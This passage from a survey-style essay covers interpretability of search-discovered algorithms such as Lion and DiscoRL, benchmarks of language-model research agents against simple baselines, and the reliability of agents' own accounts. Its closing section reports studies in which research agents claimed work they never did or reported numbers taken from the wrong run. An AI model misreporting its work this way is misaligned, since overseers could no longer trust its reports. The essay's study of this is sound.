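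The program the search produced was much messier. Late in a search, about 70% of a typical program's lines had no effect on its output, and software removed them. The remaining code still included an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that clipped the gradient. Chen and colleagues deleted the hyperbolic cosine because the program overwrote its result before using it, and the other two because they saw no loss of quality without them. Three more lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which is a roundabout way of finding the original number's sign.

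The raw program also updated its momentum in two stages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Rounding these to 0.9 and 1.1 gives

−0.1g + 1.1 × (0.1g + 0.9m) = 0.01g + 0.99m,

which is Lion's third step. Without rounding, the last coefficient is about 0.997, which means that the original program averaged gradients over a period about three times as long. Lion is therefore a cleaned-up and slightly altered version of what the search found, and later explanations apply to that version.

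Chen and colleagues suggested that taking the sign adds noise to the updates, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. As evidence, they reported that an image network trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW, but scored 77.4% on held-out images against 75.5%. This result is consistent with the noise explanation, but also with many other reasons why Lion might generalise better.

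In October 2023, eight months after Lion appeared, Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion minimises the training loss while keeping the absolute value of every weight at or below 1/λ. This limit comes from the second step of the rule, where the sign term can move a weight by at most η and weight decay shrinks it by ηλ|w|. Once |w| is above 1/λ, the decay is larger than the sign term, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient.

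When they trained a network with λ = 10, its weights were all between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. In a similar test without weight decay, the weights kept growing. It was harder to prove that Lion reduces the loss as far as the limit allows. For this they needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises during training, and they found it by working backwards from the inequalities it had to satisfy, "with some guesswork".

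The theory makes testable predictions. For instance, raising the weight decay λ should speed up training without raising the final loss, until the limit becomes so tight that it excludes the best weights. On CIFAR-10, the final loss did start to rise only above a certain value of λ. The theory also covers a family of related optimisers with other limits. Lizhang Chen, Li and Liu later showed in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that this family includes Muon, a hand-designed optimiser whose theory was also poorly understood.

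None of this explains why Lion often does better than AdamW. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) finds that Lion converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, measured in steps, so its advantage probably doesn't come from a faster convergence rate. In the original experiments, the advantage shrank with small batches and with strong distortion of the training images, but the mechanism behind this is still unclear.

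*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a second program search that also produced an optimiser based on signs. The paper calls this convergent evidence that sign updates work, but the evidence is weakened because the search came after Lion and the people who set it up knew about sign updates. The new optimiser also drops Adam's bias correction, which adjusts the running averages early in training, and adds a warm-up period with small learning rates. The paper suggests that the warm-up may do the same job as the bias correction. Training with both, with neither and with each alone would test that.

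### Programs that people could read

FunSearch, a code-evolution system that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, searched for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension where no three points lie on a line. It evolved a short function that gives every point a priority, and a fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Anyone can check that no three of the points lie on a line, so people can accept the set without knowing why the function works.

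Still, reading the code was useful. In a program for a related construction, FunSearch's developers noticed that certain coordinates played interchangeable roles. They restricted later searches to sets with this symmetry and found larger constructions than before. They could use their explanation to decide where to look for better results, as a mechanism should allow. Finding it took mathematicians who could recognise the pattern, but no special tools.

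The search was less dependable than the result. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding it again would require about 100 new runs.

More recent systems can produce readable programs cheaply. *EVIL Baseline* describes short, "fully interpretable" Python programs for three kinds of scientific inference, which a language model evolved in minutes for under a dollar. Readable code makes ablations easier to run, but reading it doesn't replace them.

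### Learning rules stored in neural networks

Some searches return a neural network that acts as the learning rule, so there is no code to read. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), researchers replaced one such network with a formula. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The search stayed within a family of algorithms that an existing theory had proved sound. These algorithms share a template, and the search had to learn only one part of it, the "drift", which discourages large changes in the agent's behaviour.

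The researchers analysed the learned drift and found features such as "rollback", a kind of optimism about actions that had earned low rewards in the past. They then wrote a closed formula with these features, which allows a direct test of the explanation. If the formula performs as well as the network, the researchers have found the features that matter.

Researchers have had less success explaining optimisers that consist entirely of a neural network. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained such optimisers for four small problems. The largest was teaching a network with 82,250 weights to recognise handwritten digits. The learned optimisers did better than three standard ones, each of which used the best of 2,500 settings.

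They examined the networks in two ways. First, they froze an optimiser's internal state and plotted its update against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimisers' curves flattened at both ends, so a very large gradient could not cause a very large step. Engineers often add this safeguard by hand and call it gradient clipping.

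Second, they looked for states in which the network settles when the gradient stays constant, and described its behaviour near those states with linear equations. With the gradient at zero, these equations took the form

v ← βv + αg,

which is the standard rule for momentum. In some of the optimisers, β exactly matched the best setting for ordinary momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found learning-rate schedules in two of the four optimisers.

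Like several standard optimisers, the learned optimisers lowered the learning rate after large gradients, but they did so through a new mechanism. A run of large gradients pushed their internal state along an S-shaped curve, towards regions where the network responds less strongly to any gradient. In the digit problem, the optimiser also used different learning rates for different layers, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues caution that they showed only a correlation there.

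The researchers say they still lacked "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They suggest that someone might be able to extract a simpler optimiser from the network. That would be a test much like building new cells from a recipe. Until then, it is hard to tell how much of the networks' advantage comes from the known mechanisms.

### Correlations without a mechanism

In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied all of the roughly 3,000 algorithms that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote to search for the lowest point of an unknown function. They ran six versions of the design system five times each, with 100 algorithms per run. They tested the algorithms on ten functions of five variables, recorded every point the algorithms tried, and calculated measures such as the distance between points and the longest stretch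 without improvement.

The better algorithms generally sampled points close together and spent less time exploring. The most successful version of the system alternated between asking the language model to refine and simplify the current algorithm and asking it to write a different one. It always kept the best algorithm found so far. Van Stein and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis can explain why some of the algorithms outperform others.

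Sampling points close together may be a result of success as well as a cause, because an algorithm that finds a good region early will spend the rest of its time there. Researchers could separate the two by changing only the step size of one good algorithm and running it again. Van Stein and colleagues urge caution because they ran each version only five times and tested only one language model.

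The same gap appears in a much larger project from Google DeepMind. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, the meta-network, to serve as the learning rule for other networks that played Atari video games. In a *Nature* commentary, Lehman (2025) writes that the resulting rule, DiscoRL, outperformed several human-designed rules, including on some tasks that were not used in the search.

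An earlier system of this kind mostly rediscovered known ideas. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) reports that its learned rule came to use something like a value function, which estimates future reward. The rule updated this estimate by a form of bootstrapping, which means correcting one estimate using a later one. Oh and colleagues found less familiar content in DiscoRL. Some of its internal predictions carried information about large rewards that were about to arrive and about how unpredictable the agent's own choices would soon be. This is a start, but knowing what a prediction tracks does not establish how the rule uses it or whether the agent would do worse without it.

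The history of the search is unlikely to supply the missing explanation. Lehman points out that the method made a long series of small, measured improvements, without the kind of insight a human designer might have. A complete log would show only that each adjustment seemed to help, not any larger reason for it. Repeating the search to see whether the same predictions emerge would also take a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), which describes a smaller search of the same kind, estimates that DiscoRL needed about 34.2 billion steps of game play to reach its best rule, roughly 150 times as many as its own search used.

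### Thompson's circuit

In the oldest and hardest case, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search in 1996 to design an electronic circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit ran on a chip with reprogrammable wiring, and Thompson let the search use only 100 of the chip's cells. The circuit had no clock, which engineers normally include to let a circuit measure time. The search scored every candidate on the physical chip instead of in a simulation, and after several thousand generations the circuit worked almost perfectly.

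Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them at a constant value. It also did worse when he loaded the same design into a different part of the chip. The circuit evidently relied on physical properties of those particular cells, such as tiny delays or electrical interference between neighbours, which ordinary digital designs avoid using. Thompson found the cells that mattered but could not fully explain how they distinguished the tones.

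The full wiring diagram did not help much because it left out properties the circuit depended on. But Lion's three steps are enough to reproduce its behaviour on another machine, apart from rounding errors.

### What made some designs easier to explain

| Design | Form | Existing theory that helped | Time until the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS-type cells | Small diagram | Work on residual networks | One to four years |
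| Lion | Three steps | Momentum, weight decay, constrained optimisation | Eight months |
| FunSearch programs | Short code | Mathematics of symmetric sets | Published with the result |
| Discovered Policy Optimisation | Network inside a fixed template | A proof covering the whole template | Published with the result |
| Learned optimisers | Whole network | Momentum, clipping, dynamical systems | About four years after early examples |
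| DiscoRL | Whole network | Value functions, bootstrapping | Partial analysis published with the result |
| Thompson's circuit | 100 cells on one chip | Little for circuits of this kind | Incomplete |

Designs seem easier to explain when they can be written down briefly. Lion and the learned optimisers do the same job, and researchers have explained Lion much more fully. But Thompson's circuit was small too, so shortness helps only if the written description includes whatever the design depends on. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) points out that searching for short programs can take a lot of computation. The search behind Lion had to evaluate about 30,000 functions for a single seed, and a similar search would take much more computation in reinforcement learning, where each test usually means running a simulation.

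Existing theory may matter as much as form. Discovered Policy Optimisation and DiscoRL both began as neural networks that learned a rule for reinforcement learning. For Discovered Policy Optimisation, researchers knew in advance what role the learned part played and why the algorithm would still be sound, and they ended up with a formula. DiscoRL had more freedom, and its rule still exists only as a network. However, a search confined to a well-understood family of algorithms can't find anything outside it.

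Effort is harder to judge, because papers rarely report how many hours people spent on an explanation. Lion attracted attention partly because it was useful. Google was already using it to predict clicks on search ads when the first paper appeared. But Lion was also short and close to existing theory, and we can't tell from these few cases which of the three advantages mattered most.

The published cases also don't show how often researchers can explain a searched design, because researchers usually don't publish failed attempts. Suppose they try to explain 100 designs and succeed with 20. If they publish half of the 20 successes and only 2 of the 80 failures, readers will see 10 explained designs and 2 unexplained ones.

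The selection can start even earlier. Xiangning Chen and colleagues picked Lion from several optimisers their search had found, partly because it was simple. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose problems that take few training steps, and analysed only the best optimiser for each. Peran and colleagues note that independent researchers have no access to the production results of AlphaEvolve, Google's larger successor to FunSearch. There is also some bias in the other direction, since people still discuss Thompson's circuit because it was so strange.

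To estimate fairly how often designs made by search can be explained, researchers would need to draw designs at random from a search's logs, before anyone knew which ones looked tidy, and spend a fixed amount of time on each. They could count a design as explained if their account correctly predicted the results of new experiments. The work on DARTS-type cells comes closest, because it covered thousands of designs from many search methods, but all of them scored highly and came from a single search space.

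## Do language-model research systems beat simple baselines?

When a language-model system produces a good program, the success may come from its search strategy, the model that wrote the candidates, or the people who set up the problem. Neural architecture search (NAS) researchers learned in 2019 to isolate the strategy's effect by comparing it with random search, and in 2026 several researchers ran similar comparisons on code evolution and research agents. Elaborate code-evolution systems often did little better than asking a language model for many programs and keeping the best. But an agent that edits training code clearly beat ordinary random search, which many NAS methods had failed to do. These findings are compatible because the first baseline samples its programs from a language model, while ordinary random search does not use one.

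### Random programs from a trained model

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) proposes two baselines. The simpler is independent sampling, in which a researcher sends a language model the same prompt many times, runs every program it writes and keeps the best. No program influences any other. For their mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues sampled 2,000 programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and let each run for up to five minutes.

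The other baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, lets the model see some earlier work. The model first writes 20 programs. Three of those that ran successfully, chosen at random, go into the next prompt with their scores, and the model writes 20 more. After ten rounds, the procedure restarts without any earlier programs. Unlike evolution, it never favours high-scoring programs when choosing which ones to show the model.

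ShinkaEvolve, the open-source code-evolution system used for comparison, is much more complicated. It maintains several separate populations of programs, chooses which programs to build on, rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones, and switches between language models based on how well each has been performing.

Independent sampling is a form of random search, but unlike a randomly drawn DARTS cell in NAS, a program sampled from Gemini reflects knowledge of which methods work. Gemini was trained on human code and text that describe most standard methods and when to use them. The random search in the Lion study found nothing nearly as good as AdamW, but someone who asks a current language model for an optimiser will probably get a working version of AdamW on the first try.

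| Baseline | Where each candidate comes from | What a tie with a search system suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in NAS | Equal chances among options that people listed | Good designs are common in the search space |
| Independent sampling | A language model answering the same prompt afresh | Good programs are common enough among those the model writes |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | A language model that has seen a few earlier programs and their scores | Choosing parents by score adds little |

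"Common enough" can still mean rare. Suppose that c of n sampled programs match ShinkaEvolve's score. If one had drawn only k of the n, the chance of including at least one match is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Gideoni and colleagues used this formula to estimate how independent sampling would do on smaller budgets. If only 10 of 2,000 programs match, 600 draws still have about a 97% chance of including one. A system that reports one excellent program after 600 attempts may therefore have needed no strategy at all, only a model that writes such a program once in 200 tries.

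### Nine mathematical problems

Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems from the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve. In one, the program has to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short checking program can score any answer. Each method could spend up to $20 on model charges per problem and received the same minimal information about the task. ShinkaEvolve used Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper models from the same 2025 family.

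ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling all tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve twice and lost five times, while sequential conditioned sampling won four and lost three. So ShinkaEvolve had some advantage over sampling with no feedback, but the advantage disappeared once the model could see three earlier programs picked at random. This comparison is rough, because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. They did adjust some of its settings in its favour, since it was not competitive with the baselines at its defaults.

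The baselines sometimes beat ShinkaEvolve with answers that were still far from the best known. The "kissing number" is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, both baselines found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, but people already knew how to place 592 before AlphaEvolve reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and the ranking of methods at $20 may not hold at a budget such as $20,000.

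Small pieces of human knowledge made as much difference as the search method. On the circle problem, independent sampling at first reached 2.632, against 2.63598 for ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues then added a function to the prompt that calculates the largest possible radii for any given set of centres, and independent sampling also reached 2.63598. ShinkaEvolve's usual starting program contains similar functions. That program also arranges the circles in rings, which showed that human knowledge could hurt as well, since two of the three ShinkaEvolve runs that began with it got stuck on worse packings. All three runs from a nearly empty program reached 2.63598.

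The clearest case is the uncertainty inequality, a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two has a distance from zero beyond which it never goes negative, and the aim is to make the product of these distances as small as possible. Mathematicians reached 0.3523 in 2017 by building the function from four polynomials and searching for the best coefficients. AlphaEvolve kept their formulation and improved the result to 0.3521, which ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached.

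Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation. They allowed eight polynomials instead of four, which covers a larger class of functions, and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the result by 0.0039, roughly 20 times the 0.0002 AlphaEvolve had gained within the old one.

Studying only the winning program and its ancestors would show how the search arrived at its coefficients, but not why the result was so much better than AlphaEvolve's. The reason was a decision people made before the search began, as was often the case in NAS. A language model can in principle write a program that reformulates the problem, but Gideoni and colleagues say nobody has yet observed this. Their evidence covers systems built on 2025 models.

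### Competitions and scaffolds

In a second test, Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with AIDE, a code-evolution system designed for machine learning competitions. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 24 hours and one GPU to produce a solution for each of ten past competitions from the website Kaggle. Sequential conditioned sampling did at least as well as AIDE on six of the ten. The paper reports that independent sampling did so on three, but its printed scores show only two.

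Programs that the model wrote in a single attempt almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the competition's description didn't mention. Gideoni and colleagues therefore let the model in both baselines read the error messages and repair each program until it worked. So feedback from running the code was essential, but AIDE's memory of past programs and its selection by score brought no clear gain. AIDE is simpler than many code-evolution systems, so the test doesn't show how a more elaborate one would have done.

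In a third test, the systems designed scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A scaffold is a program that combines up to ten calls to a language model, in this test GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The hand-made alternative was a majority vote, which runs the model on the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The majority vote did best on the 2025 questions, ahead of scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, the older system ADAS and independent sampling.

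The search systems chose their scaffolds by testing each one three times on the 30 questions from 2024, which gave too few answers to tell good scaffolds from lucky ones. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds on more answers before choosing, independent sampling found one that did about as well as a ten-answer vote. The model produced the scaffolds the same way as before, so the improvement came from better measurement.

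### Autoresearch against classical tuning

Autoresearch is a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent improves the training code for a small language model of about 50 million parameters. The agent rewrites one file, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

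In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026), Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared nine methods on this task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran with three seeds. Most could change only 14 settings, such as the network's depth, the batch size and several learning rates. A program extracted these settings from Karpathy's file, and the researchers chose their ranges. The code-editing agent could change anything in the file. All methods started from Karpathy's configuration, which scores about 0.991.

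| Method | What it could change | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | Any code in the file | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
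| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code in the file | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

CMA-ES and TPE are classical tuning programs. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the candidates that score well. TPE estimates where good trials and other trials tend to lie, then picks settings that are much more typical of the good ones. Both language models in the table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, date from early 2026.

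With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent beat random search by 0.0103, about four times the larger of the two standard deviations. It improved on Karpathy's configuration by nearly four times as much as random search did. In the 2019 NAS experiments, by contrast, the difference between search and chance was often too small to distinguish from noise.

Running out of memory probably does not explain random search's poor result. More than half of its trials failed this way, but they did so within 30 seconds, and random search still completed about 250 trials per seed, compared with about 287 for the agent.

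The difference in what the two methods could change is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the Qwen agent could choose only the 14 settings, it scored 0.9904, worse than random search in the same space. When it could edit the code, it scored 0.9814. Ferreira and colleagues did not run Opus 4.6 as an agent restricted to the 14 settings, or ask it for 300 independent rewrites of the original file, the equivalent of Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling. The result therefore shows that an agent that knows about language models and can edit the code beats random draws of the settings. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning from earlier trials and how much from what the model already knew.

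The agent did not beat classical tuning. Ferreira and colleagues write that it falls short of TPE, but the two scores differ by only 0.0002, a tenth of TPE's standard deviation, so with three seeds they are tied. Since TPE reached the same score by adjusting 14 existing settings, the agent's score is not evidence that it found a better architecture or training method.

Ferreira and colleagues designed Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. On 30% of trials, the model receives the settings CMA-ES proposes, the current state of its distribution and some recent results, and may replace the proposal. CMA-ES is updated with the result either way. With Opus 4.6, Centaur had the best average score in the study, but a strong model may not be necessary. With a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen handling 10% of trials, it reached 0.9744, though over only two seeds. When the larger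 Qwen model handled 80% of trials, the score worsened to 0.9902.

In one logged trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model switched every layer to short-range attention, rounded the batch sizes to the powers of two 64 and 131,072, and raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The revised configuration got the best score so far in that run. Ferreira and colleagues give sensible reasons for the changes, such as that short-range attention saves memory and powers of two suit the hardware. The log is a good record of what the model chose, but because the model changed four settings at once, the log has no comparison that isolates the effect of any one change.

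These results all come from one task, and the 24 hours exclude the time the language models took to answer. The agents also had no tools for looking up papers or documentation.

### 10,469 experiments on dashcam videos

An agent that only adjusts numbers offers little beyond TPE, so it matters whether agents also make useful choices about architecture. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, March 2026) argues that they do. In the study, two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos.

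In each experiment, a fixed pretrained network called the backbone turned the video frames into features, and a smaller trainable network called the encoder combined the features over time. The agents chose among six backbones and five encoders, and also chose the loss function and training settings. There were 108,000 possible combinations, not counting continuous settings. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

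Li's main evidence is an analysis of variance on 838 experiments completed after the team had fixed several bugs. The choice of backbone and encoder explained 94% of the variation in scores. But some combinations had far more experiments than others, and when Li took ten from each, the share fell to 50%. Among experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. Most of the 94% therefore reflects the single decision to use a backbone trained on video instead of still images.

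This percentage is also problematic as evidence about the agents, because it shows that architecture matters for the task, which would be true whoever chose the architectures. In Li's own follow-up on a second set of videos, architecture explained about 75% of the variation across 31 experiments that a random procedure had chosen without any agent.

A comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, against 0.965 for 50 fresh configurations drawn at random. However, Li started the agents' count after the last bug fix, when they had already seen results from thousands of earlier experiments, while random search had no earlier results to use. Li also shuffled the agents' experiments into random order, and the best score after 50 was then 0.988 on average, slightly higher than in the original order. So the agents proposed better configurations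 than uniform random sampling would, but their choices in this period show no sign of improving step by step, and the results look much like independent draws from a good set of proposals.

The agents once went beyond the original search space by proposing to join the features of three backbones. The best such design ranked tenth in the whole campaign. This is more direct evidence of architecture search than the 94%, though it is only one idea.

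The study's records are also incomplete and inconsistent. The headline result, a best average precision of 0.9245 over the whole campaign, conflicts with a score of 0.985 after 50 experiments unless the two come from different tests. Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments have fully readable configurations. Li estimates that silent errors affected about 8,975 experiments and reports that 3,003 came after the last fix, but these add up to more than 10,469.

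One of the errors is especially relevant to rationale recovery. For part of the campaign, the software ignored the agents' choice of loss function and averaged the features over time even when the configuration specified a learned weighting. A reader of the logs would see a deliberate choice followed by a score and naturally connect them, but the choice had never taken effect. The agents worked with configurations and scores and did not catch this, and people had to find the errors by reading the code.

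### Hypotheses and predictions

Some systems require an agent to reason like a scientist between attempts. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built one and tested whether the reasoning helped. For every change, the agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the result as a number, write the code, run it, and compare the outcome with the prediction. When progress stalled, another agent received a surprising assumption and an idea from an unrelated field, such as architecture, and had to start over from those.

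The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The system's program, DALE, scored an average of 0.842 across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DALE also ran 11 times as fast as STREME.

Smith then preregistered a set of ablations comparing ten versions of the system with independent samples from the same model and prompt. Seven of the ten failed to beat independent sampling. The full system did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version was a loop in which the model saw only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. On a separate genomic test, the best program from any loop and the best from independent sampling scored within 0.002 of each other.

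Smith concludes that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". One researcher's work on one task can't establish this in general, and the success of the bare loop suggests that seeing an earlier attempt does help. Gideoni and colleagues also found that sequential conditioned sampling did better than independent sampling. DALE comes with a written hypothesis and prediction for every step, a far fuller record than human designers usually keep. But in the ablations, the model could produce equally good programs without writing any of this, so the notes are a poor explanation of why the search succeeded.

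### Algorithm design by newer agents

Most of the code-evolution systems described so far get each candidate from a single request to a language model that can't run code. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) describes a newer kind of system, in which an agent works continuously and runs its own experiments before submitting a candidate. Two sets of results from August 2026 show what agents that can run their own experiments can do.

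*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research code repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm, and asked them to improve the algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU and could test its ideas with a quick approximate measure. Its code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent couldn't access scored the result. The agents used Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, and Kimi K3, all from 2026.

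To combine the ten tasks, Chi and colleagues gave the repository's original algorithm a score of 0.1 and a perfect result a score of 1. A submission that improves on the original scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement achieved / improvement possible).

The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. The best model, Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect score. In 124 attempts, the agent's final code was worse than the original or didn't work.

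Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what the agents had changed. Of 263 submissions, 141 altered only how the training ran, such as its length, learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example through a new loss function or new training signals. Those 122 averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't prove that the changes were responsible. When agents were allowed more reasoning, the share of submissions with such changes rose from 8% to 64%.

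The gains varied widely across tasks. On a pruning task, which removes weights from a network, 27 of 29 configurations (combinations of model and reasoning allowance) beat the original method. On a task that trains a model to write code, only two did. The repository's pruning method did not retrain the network after removing weights, and one agent achieved a large improvement by adding that step. On a task in which a model learned a game by trial and error, the agents with perfect scores generated optimal moves and trained the model to copy them. These were good decisions, but both retraining and imitation are standard techniques.

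One agent, asked to combine 72 trained image networks by averaging their weights, left a useful set of comparisons. It built a test that took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then compared five methods and recorded two that had failed. Weights learned by gradient descent scored 0.7020, while greedy soup, a simple known method that adds networks one at a time and keeps those that help, scored 0.7025. Anyone who later uses the result can see from these notes that gradient descent brought no gain over the simpler method.

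The other results come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible, mainly by improving the optimiser. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, by 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 reached 2,920, and GPT-5.5, an older model, reached 3,234.

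Prime Intellect, an AI company, launched at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. According to *The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary on these runs, 16 of the 18 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are no larger than that. The difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far larger, so the broad ordering is credible.

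None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models produced similar ideas, and the better ones ran better experiments. They measured the noise, repeated borderline tests and removed components that had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms from its earlier record after a new normalisation step made them useless. When single changes no longer helped Fable 5, it tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Such tests produce comparative evidence during the search. Prime Intellect published all the logs, so others can use them to see why a component is there.

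Human work also contributed to an earlier success. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps, after about 10,000 training runs between them. The company later suspected that the agents had focused too much on other people's published entries. In August, GPT-5.5 worked without internet access, and its best result was 3,234 steps. The August run was short and the rules for accepting a record were stricter, but the difference suggests that the earlier success came partly from the human entries the agents had read.

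Ideas can also come from a model's training. The July 2026 post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. In four of five runs, Fable began training with smaller images and enlarged them later. No public entry in that contest had used this technique, but it was common in similar contests on ImageNet. A borrowed idea is easier to explain than a new one because earlier literature already discusses why it works.

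Both August studies compare agents with what people had already built, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes comparing costs as well. It estimates that each further 1% improvement in the nanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, then looks for the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. These comparisons measure how useful agents are, but not whether their long sequences of experiments improve on the model's first ideas. On AI4AI-Bench, one could test this by asking the same model for independent rewrites of the training code, trying each on the quick measure and submitting the best. About 16 rewrites would be fair, because the GPT-5.6 agents typically ran that many evaluations in their four hours at the highest reasoning setting.

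## Can a research agent's own account of its choices be trusted?

Unlike a NAS program, a research agent may write down a hypothesis, a plan and an explanation for every change it makes. This can be a better record than most people leave, since developers rarely note the alternatives they considered. One of the AI4AI-Bench agents recorded even the methods that had failed. If such notes are accurate, much of the work of recovering the agent's reasons is already done.

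Nothing guarantees that an agent's stated reasons are accurate. A complete DARTS log records the actual reason for a connection, because the α values in it determined the choice. But when an agent writes that it halved the batch size to fit more training steps into five minutes, the explanation and the new batch size are separate outputs of the language model. The explanation may describe what led to the change, or it may be a plausible reason that the model would have written anyway. Even an agent that reports its reasons correctly can be wrong about why its design works.

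### Reports and the runs behind them

An agent's description of what it did is the easiest part of its account to check, because the files are still there. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A language model then compared the papers with the agents' files and failed 114 of the 135, most often because the agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

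Few of the wrong numbers seem to be entirely invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such mistakes are especially damaging to comparative evidence. Suppose a paper reports 91% for a new design and 89% for the baseline, but the 89% comes from a run in which the agent trained the baseline for half as long. Both numbers are real, but they don't show that the new design is better.

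Searching the files for a reported number rarely catches such mistakes. In this sample, it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right result. People judged that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a claim that fails the check needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong.

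The failure rate also depends on which language model does the checking. In a sample of 30 papers, a second model passed twice as many as the first. The rate depends even more on the agent. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found mismatches between the paper and the files in 77% of cases for Kimi Code, 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex, three widely used coding agents.

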